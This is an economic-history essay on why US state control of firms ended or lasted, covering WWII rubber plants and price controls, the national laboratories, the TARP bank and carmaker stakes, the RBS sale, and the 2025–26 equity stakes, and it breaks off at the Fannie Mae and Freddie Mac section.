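Early in the war the United States lost access to nearly all its natural rubber, and the government created an industry that could make a million tons of synthetic rubber a year. Officials drew up a first plan to sell the plants in 1946, according to the US Senate's *Synthetic Rubber* (1958). But the Rubber Act of 1948 forbade a sale, though it declared that government ownership should end as soon as national security allowed. It also let the government require manufacturers to use synthetic rubber in certain products.

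In a message to Congress in January 1950, Truman asked for authority to sell the government's synthetic rubber plants (American Presidency Project, 1950). He admitted that a sale would be awkward, because the main type of synthetic rubber, used in tyres, could not compete if natural rubber became much cheaper. If the government stopped requiring companies to use the synthetic type, private owners might close the plants. If it kept the requirement, it would have to make sure that the owners treated those companies fairly.

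Congress extended the Act instead, and Truman signed the extension the day before North Korea invaded the South. By January 1952 the plants were producing at a rate of 850,000 tons a year, up from 270,000 two years earlier. Truman now advised Congress to put off selling the tyre-rubber plants (Truman Library, 1952). Most natural rubber came from Southeast Asia, where he feared a communist invasion. He also thought that separate owners might fail to coordinate plants that had worked as a single system.

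The same message describes how state ownership of butyl plants discouraged the private producers who could have made it unnecessary. Demand for butyl, the rubber used in inner tubes, was well above what the government's two plants could make. The law allowed private firms to build more, but they were reluctant to compete with a government that sold at cost. Truman gave this as a reason to sell the butyl plants even while the Korean War went on.

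In 1953 President Eisenhower approved a plan to sell 28 synthetic rubber plants for a reported $350 million, about $200 million below cost, according to TIME. Congress created a sales commission that August and required it to report by January 1955, and most of the plants passed to private owners later in 1955. By then the fighting in Korea had stopped, and an improved synthetic rubber was already better than natural rubber in most tyre treads.

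So control seems to have been useful for most of the delay, since a government without any rubber plants would have had good reason to build some in 1950. The companies and universities that ran the research programme are a better example of a constituency, a group that depends on an arrangement and defends it. They also received the programme's money and, according to the Senate study, were tempted to run it for their own convenience. Research contracts with universities continued after the plants were sold, and the government kept its rubber laboratories until 1957.

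### Weighing the explanations

Expiry dates explain a good deal about why price control ended. A deadlock between Congress and the president leaves an ordinary law in force, but it ends controls that are due to expire, as it did on 30 June 1946. In the terms of Fernandez and Rodrik's model, an expiry date makes status quo bias work toward ending control.

But Congress can renew an expiring law, and it restored price control within a month and extended the Rubber Act twice. The Defense Plant Corporation's parent, a federal lending agency, lasted for more than two decades, although President Hoover had meant it to wind down after two years. An expiry date can end a price ceiling, but a state-owned factory still belongs to the state until somebody buys it.

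Temporary staff made it easier to close the War Production Board. Many of its senior officials were businessmen on loan, some of them still on their companies' payrolls, so they had jobs to return to. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because two agencies with large paid staffs also closed within a few years. The Office of Price Administration had tens of thousands of employees, and the agency selling war surplus had more than 58,000 in the autumn of 1946. A large staff is evidently not enough to save an agency if few people outside it want it to continue.

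Business wanted the controls gone. *Destructive Creation*, by the historian Mark Wilson, describes a war economy in which business leaders headed government agencies while their industries came to depend on public investment. According to UNC Charlotte's *Historian's Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II*, Wilson also found strong hostility to regulation, and a publicity campaign in which industry praised its own part in the war effort and dismissed the government's. A public that credited private industry with wartime production had little reason to want state factories. But companies had conflicting interests in how the plants were sold, and Reynolds and Kaiser gained at Alcoa's expense. Business opposition also does not easily explain why selling the rubber plants took six years longer than selling the aluminium plants.

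The 1946 election came too late to explain much of why the controls ended. A House with a Democratic majority had voted in April to weaken price control, and Truman had freed meat prices three weeks before the election. The election result probably hastened the end of the remaining controls.

Strong consumer demand made production controls pointless, but it was also the best argument for price control, because prices would jump without it. After years of shortages, people had savings and wanted cars, houses and refrigerators, so manufacturers were eager for plants and tools. At one sale of surplus machine tools in Ohio, more than a hundred buyers queued overnight and bought $3 million worth in about an hour. Voters were angry about high prices in July and about empty butchers' shops in October. The meat shortage did more damage to the Office of Price Administration, because people could blame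 the controls for it.

The most important reason was the end of the war. Everyone could see that it was over, so officials could not easily claim that the controls still served their original purpose. The sales slowed when a new military threat appeared. The freeze of April 1948 and the delay over rubber are both consistent with this, and neither expiry dates nor business pressure explains them. The other factors better explain how quickly each control ended once its purpose had gone.

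### What stayed, and what it means for the ratchet

Some wartime measures outlasted the war. Federal rent control lasted into the early 1950s, and New York kept its own version. Landlords could not build enough housing in a few months to end the shortage, and tenants were numerous and easy to organise. The army kept a reserve of arms plants, some of which contractors still run for it, and the government kept its atomic plants. Employers still deduct income tax from wages, which Congress first required on a large scale in 1943.

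Congress also restored the power to direct production, passing the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than eleven weeks after the invasion of South Korea. The Act let the president allocate materials, requisition property, finance new capacity with loans and purchase commitments, and make companies accept defence orders and fill them ahead of others. It also authorised controls on prices, wages and consumer credit. Officials soon revived the Controlled Materials Plan, the wartime system for sharing out steel, copper and aluminium.

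The case shows that a government does not always keep the control of firms it takes in a crisis. This is consistent with Higgs, who expected a large retreat after each crisis and cared about what remained. The strongest evidence for his view is how quickly Congress and officials rebuilt the controls in 1950, using methods they had already tested. But they did so for a new war, and a country that had never had a War Production Board might have created one then, more slowly and with more mistakes.

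The later history of the Defense Production Act shows that powers tend to last when few people notice their effects. Congress let the Act's powers over prices, wages and requisition lapse in 1953. It has renewed the powers over defence orders, materials and industrial finance more than fifty times, and officials have recently threatened to use the Act against AI developers. Price control affected every shop and household, so millions of people noticed when it caused shortages. A priority order affects a few companies, which the government pays, and customers whose orders are delayed as a result may never learn why.

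## Why did the US national laboratories outlive their founding missions?

While the US government was looking for buyers for its aluminium plants, it decided to keep the laboratories and factories of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred them to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission became the owner of all the country's plutonium and enriched uranium, and of every plant able to make enough of either for a bomb.

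Congress expected to revise the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, because nobody could yet tell how atomic energy would affect the economy. In 1954 it let private companies own reactors, and in the 1990s the government sold its uranium enrichment business. But the government kept ownership of the laboratories, and the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors added new ones.

The Department of Energy now has 17 national laboratories. The staff numbers in National Laboratories' *Our Labs* add up to about 60,000, though some of the counts are old. The department's own funding for the laboratories comes to $21.4 billion for 2026, according to its *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026). Slightly more than half goes to the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore.

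### Who owns a laboratory and who works for it

All but one of the laboratories are government-owned and contractor-operated. The government owns the buildings and equipment, and a university, company or non-profit runs the laboratory under contract and employs the scientists. Because the scientists are not federal employees, they can consult for industry and join start-ups (Higinbotham, *DOE Overview*). Federal limits on pay and hiring also mostly don't apply to them. The government devised the arrangement for the Manhattan Project, and the Department of Energy's *Corporate Overview* (2021) credits it with helping to keep the laboratories vital.

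Ames Laboratory in Iowa has the smallest budget. Iowa State University runs it, and it had the equivalent of 306 full-time employees in 2023, according to National Laboratories' *FY23 Lab at a Glance* (2025). The Department of Energy is giving the laboratory $48.9 million in 2026 and spending another $0.8 million on the federal office that oversees it.

The contracts run for up to five years, and the department must review the laboratory's work before renewing one. Gallo (2026), in *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*, notes that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has operated under the same contract since 1964. Other laboratories have changed contractors. Sandia has had three main contractors since 1949, but when a new one takes over, most of the staff move to its payroll and carry on with the same work. An expiry date helped to end price control in 1946, but when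 a laboratory's contract expires, the department can replace the contractor and keep the laboratory running.

### How the laboratories found new work

The wartime laboratories were founded to build an atomic bomb before Germany did, and they had finished it by August 1945. Los Alamos had more weapons to design because of the Cold War, but the other laboratories needed different work.

*The National Labs* (Westwick 2003) traces how the laboratories spread from weapons and reactors into physics, biology and medicine between 1947 and 1974. Westwick treats them as a system with a common purpose and a single head, whose members kept pursuing different aims. They competed for the Atomic Energy Commission's money, so each had reason to propose work that its rivals were not doing. In 1948 Berkeley and Brookhaven both wanted a large particle accelerator, and the commission paid for one at each. In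 1952 it opened Livermore as a competitor to Los Alamos. This competition gave most of the laboratories several lines of work, so they could usually survive losing one.

Reactor development was the first big replacement for the laboratories' founding missions. Argonne and Oak Ridge designed reactors, and from 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission tested them at a site in Idaho. By the time private companies were building their own reactors, high-energy physics was growing, and the commission added laboratories for it in California in 1962 and Illinois in 1967. The oil embargo of 1973 created a demand for energy research. Congress abolished the commission the next year, and its laboratories passed to a new energy research agency and then, in 1977, to the Department of Energy. A laboratory for solar energy opened in Colorado that year.

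The laboratories' genomics work grew out of their research on how radiation damages genes. When the Department of Energy proposed sequencing the human genome in 1986, some biologists suspected that it was looking for work for idle weapons scientists. But the National Institutes of Health, which had no weapons laboratories to protect, soon joined the project and took on the larger share.

The weapons laboratories lost their main way of checking designs after the last US nuclear test, in September 1992. The government paid them to replace testing with simulation, using supercomputers, powerful lasers and experiments without a nuclear explosion to predict how ageing warheads would behave. Their computing skills later gave them a part in the government's work on AI.

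### Constituencies

The laboratories have supporters in both parties, for different reasons. At a hearing in February 2025 (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs*, 2025), the Republican Randy Weber credited one laboratory with helping to develop hydraulic fracturing. Gas from fracturing had turned an import terminal in his Texas district into an export terminal. Deborah Ross, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, praised the laboratories' work on clean energy and grid resilience. Another member, Chuck Fleischmann, represents the Tennessee district that includes Oak Ridge and chairs the subcommittee that drafts the Energy Department's budget.

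The Trump administration tested this support in its budget request for 2026. Utility Dive reported that the administration wanted to cut the renewable energy laboratory in Colorado to $299 million and Pacific Northwest to $548 million. Friends of PNNL, which includes former employees, warned in a local newspaper that Pacific Northwest might lay off about 1,100 people. Even the energy secretary, Chris Wright, told senators he was "very open" to a larger budget for the laboratories, according to FedScoop's *national laboratories*. Congress gave the Colorado laboratory $510 million and Pacific Northwest $776 million. For 2027, the administration has again asked for deep cuts to both, but 27% more for the three weapons laboratories.

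Such pressure counts as lock-in only if state control helped to create it, as it plainly did at Los Alamos. Before the army arrived in 1943, the site had a boys' school and some homesteads. The laboratory now employs at least 10,000 people, in a county of about 19,000. The 1946 Act slightly strengthened local dependence on the laboratory by letting the commission pay local governments in place of the property taxes they had lost.

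But local support did not save the factories. Rocky Flats in Colorado made plutonium cores for warheads, and Mound and Fernald in Ohio and Pinellas in Florida made other materials and parts. All four had workers, contractors and members of Congress to speak for them, yet they closed around the end of the Cold War. The department's tables still list the sites, most now at a few million dollars each, because the land needs looking after. Pollution hastened some of the closures, but the factories also had little to offer once the government needed fewer warheads, while the laboratories could offer research on almost anything.

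New laboratories have also been easier to stop than old ones. In 1993 Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a huge accelerator under construction in Texas, after the government had spent about $2 billion on it. The project had not yet had time to attract thousands of users whose careers depended on it. Its estimated cost had also more than doubled, however, so its newness may not be the only reason it was easier to cancel.

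### Sunk capabilities

Nobody has much reason to buy a national laboratory. The buildings at Ames would cost $133 million to replace, but a buyer without a federal contract would pay far less, because few private customers want the laboratory's work. The laboratory system also has 28 large research facilities, such as X-ray sources and accelerators, that outside scientists can use. Most academic users pay nothing to use them, so a private owner would have to start charging these users.

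Knowledge is harder to replace than equipment. In 1989 a weapons plant at Oak Ridge stopped making a classified material code-named Fogbank. When the government needed it again about a decade later, almost everyone who understood the process had left and the records were poor. Engineers had to work out the process again, which delayed the refurbishment of a warhead.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that politicians hesitate to close agencies because closing one is irreversible and replacing it is expensive. Suppose a laboratory costs $1 billion a year and its work is worth $900 million, so closing it would save $100 million a year. Rebuilding it in an emergency would cost $5 billion. If the chance of such an emergency is 5% a year, keeping the laboratory avoids an expected cost of $250 million a year, and it should stay open. If the chance is 1%,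 the expected cost is $50 million a year, and it should close. Above the break-even point of 2%, the government is right to keep the laboratory even if nobody would build it today. Few people can tell a 1% chance from a 5% one, and many of those best placed to estimate it work at the laboratory and so have an interest in keeping it open.

### Secrecy

The 1946 Act made nuclear information secret from the moment of discovery, a rule later nicknamed "born secret". The Act's "restricted data" covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing their materials or using those materials for power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. The commission could not sign a contract until the contractor agreed to keep the data from anyone the FBI had not investigated. Congress also revoked all patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for making their materials,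 and paid the owners. Without the government's permission, a company that hoped to compete with Los Alamos could not read the research, patent an improvement or show its own staff a design.

Secrecy also left politicians dependent on the laboratories' own judgement. When President Clinton backed a complete ban on nuclear tests in August 1995, he cited assurances from the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories that they could maintain the arsenal through the new simulation programme instead of testing. The directors may well have been right, but hardly anyone outside the laboratories could have contradicted them, and the programme they endorsed would fund the laboratories' work for decades. The need for a second opinion also became a reason to keep both Los Alamos and Livermore, since each could check the other's classified designs.

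Secrecy cannot be the main explanation for the whole system. The physics laboratories in Illinois and California have also survived, although they publish most of their research, and Rocky Flats closed despite being highly secret.

### Why the reformers failed

By the early 1990s the weapons laboratories no longer had a Soviet adversary or nuclear tests to conduct. One proposal was to have them work for American industry. The American Prospect (1992) argued that if the laboratories did not exist, the country would have to create them. This argument is close to the test for lock-in, but it concerned helping industry, a very different purpose from the one for which the government had built them.

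In 1994 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, asked Robert Galvin, the former head of Motorola, to lead a task force on the laboratories' future. Most of its 23 members had no long association with the laboratories. The task force released its findings in February 1995, and the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Overview* summarises them. It rejected commercial technology as a mission and found it "ironic" that the laboratories were searching so hard for new missions when they had plenty to do in their old ones. It judged the system too large for its work and blamed this on poor management, surplus capacity in weapons design and political resistance to cuts.

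The Galvin task force's main complaint was that the Department of Energy and Congress interfered too much in how the laboratories worked. It advised the department to act as a customer, paying for results without telling the laboratories how to produce them (Yarris, 1995, *Galvin Task Force releases findings on DOE's national laboratories*). A non-profit body would govern the laboratories, and federal funding would continue. This would have returned many decisions to private managers while leaving the laboratories dependent on one buyer.

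Some members of Congress wanted to go further and introduced bills to abolish the department, cut laboratory staff by a third or more, and set up a commission to close laboratories, modelled on the one that was closing military bases. None became law, and the government did not adopt Galvin's plan either. Charles Curtis, a senior department official, and two co-authors replied in *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in 1997. They described the many earlier studies as a mountain of incompatible recommendations, and argued that the latest proposals either attacked the wrong problems or were unlikely to succeed. The department would reform its own management instead.

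The task force had made it easy to accept part of its advice and ignore the rest. It said the system was too big but named no laboratory to close. According to Physics Today, the report raised hopes at the laboratories because it addressed many of their directors' complaints. The task force also expected independence to bring about much of the shrinking, by making the laboratories compete and drop redundant work, so a government that refused to grant independence also lost that pressure to shrink. The military base commission had worked by giving Congress a single list to accept or reject, so that no member could rescue one base. The task force provided no such list, so every laboratory could rely on its own defenders.

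### Do government agencies die?

The laboratories' survival would need little explanation if government bodies almost never closed. The political scientist Herbert Kaufman seemed to show this in 1976, when he reported that only 27 (about 15%) of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973.

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, pointed out that Kaufman's method misses any agency created after 1923 and terminated before 1973. Kaufman had also left out agencies outside the main departments, which may be less durable. Lewis followed 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. By 1997, 251 of them had been terminated, which is 59%, although the article gives 62%. The difference between the two studies is larger as a yearly rate, at about 0.3% for Kaufman's agencies and almost 4% for Lewis's.

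An agency was about 67% more likely to end in a given year if the president came from a different party than the president in office when it was created. Divided government protected agencies, which may have helped the laboratories in 1995, when a Democratic president faced a Republican Congress. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, also found high mortality in an earlier group, with only 16 of 63 bodies founded in Franklin Roosevelt's first term still existing in 2007.

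At a constant 4% annual risk of closure, a laboratory founded in 1947 would have had about one chance in 25 of reaching 2026. This doesn't show that the laboratories are extraordinarily durable. Lewis excluded research institutions, so the 4% rate may not apply to them. A list of today's 17 laboratories also has the same flaw as Kaufman's sample, because it omits the ones that closed, such as Mound, which was originally called a laboratory.

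Lewis was also counting organizations that ended, and their work often moves elsewhere. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories outlived it. Republicans abolished the Bureau of Mines in 1995, but its research centre in Albany, Oregon, went to the Department of Energy and is now part of a national laboratory. For state control, whether the facility survives matters more than whether the agency above it does.

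### Useful or locked in?

The simplest alternative to lock-in is that the laboratories lasted because they stayed useful. The closed factories fit this explanation, and so does genomics, where another agency with its own budget chose to join. Galvin's task force, though critical of the laboratories, also thought they did long-term, risky research with equipment that companies and universities could not afford.

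Survival alone, though, is poor evidence of usefulness. James, Petrovsky and colleagues studied British executive agencies between 1989 and 2012 and found that agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close than others. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, and the replacements did no better. British agencies differ from American laboratories, but the result shows that governments don't reliably close bad performers.

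A fair test would have the laboratories compete with universities and companies for the same projects, with judges who have no stake in the result. Galvin's task force proposed regular comparisons of this sort. If a laboratory kept losing but kept its budget, that would be strong evidence of lock-in. Demand for the research machines is weaker evidence of the laboratories' value than it looks, because free access also attracts users who wouldn't pay for it. The fees companies pay for private use of the same machines are more informative.

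A country with nuclear weapons would want at least one weapons laboratory, but it is less clear that the United States needs three, or needs them at their present size. The American stockpile has shrunk by more than 80% since the late 1980s, yet all three laboratories remain. Los Alamos's budget rose from $1.1 billion in 1998 to $5.1 billion in 2026, while consumer prices roughly doubled. Old warheads may be harder to maintain without tests, and Los Alamos has also taken over making plutonium cores from Rocky Flats. To find out how much of the increase those tasks required, Congress would need an estimate from people who are cleared to see the work but have no job or contract that depends on it.

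## Why were most of the company stakes taken in the 2008 crisis sold within a few years?

The US government could end the stakes it took in the financial crisis much more easily than its control of the nuclear weapons laboratories, because investors regularly buy shares in banks and car companies, while few people would buy a laboratory. Under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), which Congress created in October 2008, the Treasury supported more than 700 institutions and ended up with large holdings in five companies: the carmakers General Motors (GM) and Chrysler, the insurer AIG, the bank Citigroup, and Ally Financial, which lends to car buyers and dealers. By the end of 2014, it had sold its holdings in all five.

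| Company | Public money committed | Peak share held | Final sale | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup | $45 billion | 34% | December 2010 | $12 billion gain |
| Chrysler | $12.5 billion | 9.9% | July 2011 | $1.3 billion loss |
| AIG | $182.3 billion | 92% | December 2012 | $22.7 billion gain |
| General Motors | $50.2 billion | 60.8% | December 2013 | $10.5 billion loss |
| Ally | $17.2 billion | 73.8% | December 2014 | $2.4 billion gain |

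The peak shares and the GM figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, and most of the others come from the Treasury. The gains and losses include dividends and interest, but not the government's borrowing costs or what a private investor would have charged for the risk. The programme's inspector general, whose figures leave out dividends and interest, reported larger losses of $11.2 billion on GM, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Taxpayers’ bill for GM bailout* (2014), and $2.9 billion on Chrysler, according to AP. The AIG total combines the Treasury's money with the Federal Reserve's, and the Fed made $17.7 billion of the gain.

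### Rules that favoured a sale

In 2009 the Obama administration announced that it did not want to own shares longer than necessary and would sell them as soon as practicable. It would set conditions before investing, and afterward would vote only on directors and major events such as a merger. When the Treasury sold its last Citigroup shares, one of its officials named "getting the government out of the business of owning stakes in private companies" as a goal (U.S. Treasury, *Taxpayers Receive $10.5 Billion in Proceeds Today from Final Sale*).

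The administration set severe conditions for rescuing GM. It rejected the company's first recovery plan, removed its chief executive, Rick Wagoner, and chose most of the new company's first board. GM planned to close 13 of its 47 American plants and cut its American workforce from 91,000 to 75,000. In Shleifer and Vishny's model, politicians who control a firm usually want it to employ more people than it needs, so we would expect the opposite. But the cuts helped the government sell its stake. GM's workers had needed the rescue, but once the company was making money, their jobs no longer depended on who owned the shares. Hardly any group therefore had a reason to defend the government's stake. The car workers' union might have done so, but its health fund for retirees was itself a large GM shareholder and stood to gain from a higher share price.

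A trust gave AIG further protection from politicians. The Federal Reserve's first loan to the insurer came with a claim to almost 80% of the company, and the Fed put this stake in the trust. Three independent trustees voted the shares, and the Treasury was to receive any proceeds. The trust ended in January 2011, when AIG repaid the Fed and the Treasury took direct ownership of 92% of the company. According to Insurance Journal's *Timeline of U.S. Government's Rescue, Sale of AIG* (2012), the Treasury began selling that May and sold its whole stake in six public offerings over nineteen months.

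The TARP law let the Treasury keep the stakes it had bought for as long as it liked. The Treasury's power to make new investments expired in October 2010, which stopped the programme from spreading to more companies but did not force any sales. Congress also required the proceeds of sales to go towards reducing the public debt, so officials who sold the GM stake could not put the money into another firm.

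The U.S. Treasury's exit from Chrysler depended partly on a private buyer. The Italian carmaker Fiat had an option to buy the Treasury's shares during the twelve months after Chrysler repaid its government loan. Chrysler repaid it on 24 May 2011, and three days later Fiat committed to buying the shares, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Announces Agreement to Exit Remaining Stake in Chrysler Group LLC*.

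The companies had their own reasons to want the government out. TARP limited executives' pay, and GM also had to file extra reports and could not own corporate jets. Critics called the company "Government Motors", and GM believed that the name put off customers. In December 2012 it bought 200 million of its shares from the Treasury at $27.50 each, when the market price was about $25.50, so it paid a premium of roughly $400 million. *Auto Industry Financing Program* (2013), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, records company officials' explanation for the premium. They said that the purchase weakened the stigma and let investors know when the Treasury would leave, and that the Treasury also agreed to drop some of its rules.

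### What selling early cost

The Treasury first sold GM shares in November 2010, when the company returned to the stock market. The Treasury received $33.00 a share but needed $44.59 to be on course to recover its money, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel (2011), which Congress set up to monitor the programme.

Each sale below the break-even price raised the price that the remaining shares had to reach. By September 2013 the Treasury still had $15.82 billion to recover and only 101.3 million shares left:

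$15.82 billion / 101.3 million = $156 a share

GM was trading at about $36. The Treasury sold the last of its shares that December.

The figure of $156 makes the early sales look much more expensive than they were. In late December 2013 the share price came close to $42, its highest since the flotation. If the Treasury had kept all 912 million of its shares until then and managed to sell them all at that price, it would have received about $38 billion instead of $29 billion. Waiting until then could therefore have brought in at most $9 billion more, before interest, and taxpayers would still have lost money on GM. Waiting was also risky, as the shares were worth less than $20 each in the summer of 2012.

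The Treasury took price into account when selling its stakes. It sold no GM shares for two years after the flotation, while the price was mostly low, and resumed selling the month after President Obama won re-election. The pause may also have suited Obama, who was campaigning on the rescue of the car industry.

The Treasury told its critics that it had invested in GM to save the American car industry, never to make a profit, Lincoln Daily News reported. There is also a good financial argument for selling before breaking even. A share trading at $36 is no more likely to rise because the government needs $156 to break even, since investors don't care what the government paid. A government that waits to break even is betting public money on a single company, and in GM's case government ownership may have been hurting sales.

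Ally took a year longer than GM because it was in worse shape. Its mortgage unit had lost about $17 billion between 2007 and 2009, and nobody knew how much of the unit's debts Ally would have to bear. As a bank holding company, Ally also needed the Federal Reserve's permission to buy back shares. In early 2013, it was the only one of 18 banks to fall below the required level of capital in the Fed's test of how they would cope with a severe recession. Ally settled most of the mortgage claims that year and then raised $1 billion from private investors. The U.S. Treasury's *Ally Financial Timeline* shows the sales that followed, beginning with a $5.9 billion buyback in November 2013.

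### Why Britain needed until 2025

The British government also wanted to sell its bank shares, but it took almost seventeen years to sell its entire stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), now called NatWest. It put in £45.5 billion in 2008 and 2009 and held as much as 84% of the bank. A state company managed the shares at arm's length from ministers. By the time the government sold the last shares on 30 May 2025, it had recovered about £35 billion, so it lost about £10 billion, not counting the cost of borrowing.

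The delay was mainly due to RBS's problems, which held down its share price. The bank lost money every year from 2008 to 2016, and its total losses exceeded the cost of the rescue. Investors did not know how large a penalty it would pay in the United States for selling bad mortgage securities until 2018, when it agreed to pay the Justice Department $4.9 billion. The European Commission had also made the sale of about 300 branches a condition of the rescue, and RBS spent years failing to complete it.

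Ministers also disliked selling at a visible loss. The government had paid about 500 pence a share on average. It sold its first shares in 2015 at 330 pence, after the governor of the Bank of England advised that further delay could be costly. The opposition attacked the loss, and the government then waited three years before selling the next batch at 271 pence. From 2021 it sold steadily, partly to the bank itself and partly in small amounts on the stock market, as the US Treasury had done with Citigroup and GM. The price passed 500 pence again in 2025, when the government had hardly any shares left.

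The British government also rescued another bank, Lloyds, in the crisis and took a 43% stake, but Lloyds recovered sooner than RBS, and the government sold its last shares in 2017 at a small profit. British politics alone therefore cannot explain the delay at RBS. In the United States, one set of principles covered all five companies, yet the Treasury sold its stake in Citigroup four years before its stake in Ally. Governments that had committed to selling seem to have done so once they could get a tolerable price, and each company's condition largely decided when that was. Without such a commitment, recovery is not enough to end state control, since Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also became profitable again and are still under government control.

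The British case also shows that a promise to be a passive shareholder can fail under pressure. In July 2023 NatWest's chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted discussing the politician Nigel Farage's account with a journalist. The state was then the bank's largest shareholder, with about 39%. The board declared its full confidence in Rose, but she resigned within hours of press reports that the prime minister and the chancellor had serious concerns. She might have had to resign from a fully private bank too, but NatWest's board had backed her until the government's concerns were reported.

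### The stakes of 2025 and 2026

The United States has since begun to buy shares in companies that are not failing. CFR's tracker listed 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by July 2026. On 1 December, CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* reported that President Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. The Congressional Research Service (2026) has examined possible stakes in AI firms. Counts vary with the definition of a stake. For example, the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) includes pending deals, rights to buy shares later and the US Steel golden share, but leaves out the government's development bank, which Congress has expressly allowed to buy minority stakes.

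The largest of the stakes is in Intel. The government bought 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, using $5.7 billion in grants that had not yet been paid out and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the military. It promised to vote with Intel's board, with limited exceptions. This restricts it more than the TARP principles did, because under those the Treasury could vote freely on directors. But the terms that Intel announced set no date or condition for a sale, whereas in 2009 the government had promised to hold shares no longer than necessary. The terms also cancelled the government's rights to reclaim an earlier $2.2 billion grant and to share in the resulting profits, "to create permanency of capital".

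Other deals combine shares with loans or orders. The Defense Department put $400 million into MP Materials, which mines rare earths, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The department also lent $620 million to Vulcan Elements, which makes rare-earth magnets, and took the right to buy shares in the company. The Commerce Department gave Vulcan another $50 million and took the same amount in equity, according to the Washington Examiner's *List*. If the government sold its shares in companies like these, it would still be lending to them or guaranteeing their prices.

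In early November 2026 the government still held all its Intel shares. Phillips (2026) calculated in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* that their value had fallen from about $61 billion in June to about $24 billion. That was still about $15 billion more than the government had paid.

### Why these stakes may last longer

A rescue has a recognisable end, because the company no longer needs it once it can raise money from private investors. The US government's stake in Intel is meant to keep advanced chipmaking in the United States, and no event would show that the government had finished. Officials can justify keeping the stake as a success if Intel does well, and if it does badly, the country still needs a chipmaker and selling would look like abandoning the company.

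A government that hopes to make a profit also has a reason to delay selling, since rising shares may rise further and falling ones may recover. The Treasury could sell its GM shares at a loss because it had never promised a profit.

Companies in which the government now holds stakes have less reason to push it out than those rescued in 2008. Intel's announced terms include no limits on pay, and its shares rose by more than 300% in the year after news of its talks with the government. Fortune (2026) said that government involvement had undoubtedly lifted the share prices of many of the companies concerned, though strong demand for chips must explain some of Intel's rise. GM paid extra to end the government's shareholding, but in 2026 investors were trying to guess which company the government would buy into next. Investors who bought shares for that reason would lose money if the government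 sold, so the policy is giving some shareholders a reason to support it.

Congress is also watching the new stakes less closely. The TARP law required GAO to report every sixty days, and the inspector general published a running estimate of the losses. The government took the new stakes under several older laws, including the Defense Production Act and the CHIPS Act, which funds chip factories. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump administration's dealing in companies is on shaky ground* argues that Congress meant these laws for other kinds of support, and that using them to buy shares may be illegal. Roytburg points out that private companies do not have to file public reports with the stock market regulator, so outsiders may not be able to tell what the government owns or what it is worth.

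It is too early to say that any of these stakes is locked in. The Treasury held its GM shares for sixteen months before selling any, and the government has held its Intel shares for about as long. Intel's shares are easy to sell, and a future president could sell them gradually, as the Treasury did with GM's. A president from another party might want to, since in Lewis's study a change of party made agencies more likely to close. But the government is still buying into new companies, and it has not published a plan for selling its Intel shares.

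## Why are Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac still under government control?

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recovered from the 2008 crisis, as GM and AIG did. Together they earned almost $8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but the government still controls both. This is partly because the terms of their rescue now give the Treasury a claim on the firms that grows as fast as their profits. The agencies that wrote those terms could rewrite them to release the firms, but they have not, largely because lenders, investors and several administrations have considered control safer than any exit.

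### What the firms do

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders rather than lending to home buyers themselves. The lenders can use the money to make new loans. The two firms combine the mortgages into securities, sell the securities to investors and, for a fee, promise to pay if the borrowers don't. They guarantee more than $6.6 trillion of these securities, or nearly half of all US mortgage debt on single-family homes, according to the New York Fed's *How Changes to GSE Ownership Structure Could Affect the Agency MBS Market* (2026).

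Congress chartered both firms, but before 2008 they belonged to private shareholders. Investors assumed that the government would never let the firms fail, although it had made no such promise and the firms had to state on their bonds that the United States did not guarantee them. Layton, who ran Freddie Mac from 2012 to 2019, explains in *The GSE Conservatorships* (2023) that this assumption let the firms borrow at interest rates just above the Treasury's. They used the money to build investment portfolios of $1.5 trillion, on which each tenth of a percentage point saved in interest is worth $1.5 billion a year. A study that Layton commissioned at Freddie Mac found that virtually all the profit on the portfolios came from cheap borrowing.

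The firms held little capital to absorb losses, and they spent some of their profits on lobbying. In 2004 they defeated an attempt by the administration and the Federal Reserve to limit their portfolios. In mid-2008, as mortgages lost value, investors began to doubt the government's unwritten guarantee, and the firms had trouble replacing maturing debt.

### The rescue

That September, FHFA put both firms into conservatorship, which Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called a "time out". The Treasury also replaced the unwritten guarantee with a written one. If either firm's liabilities exceeded its assets at the end of a quarter, the Treasury would pay it the difference, up to a limit.

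The U.S. Treasury's *Note 7. Investments in Government-Sponsored Enterprises* (2026) describes what the government received in return. Each firm gave it senior preferred stock, a class of shares that ranks ahead of all the others. The stock initially carried a claim of $1 billion, which grew by a dollar for every dollar the firm drew from the Treasury. The firm had to pay a yearly dividend of 10% of the claim. The Treasury also received warrants to buy 79.9% of each firm's common stock for almost nothing until 7 September 2028.

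### A claim that grows with profits

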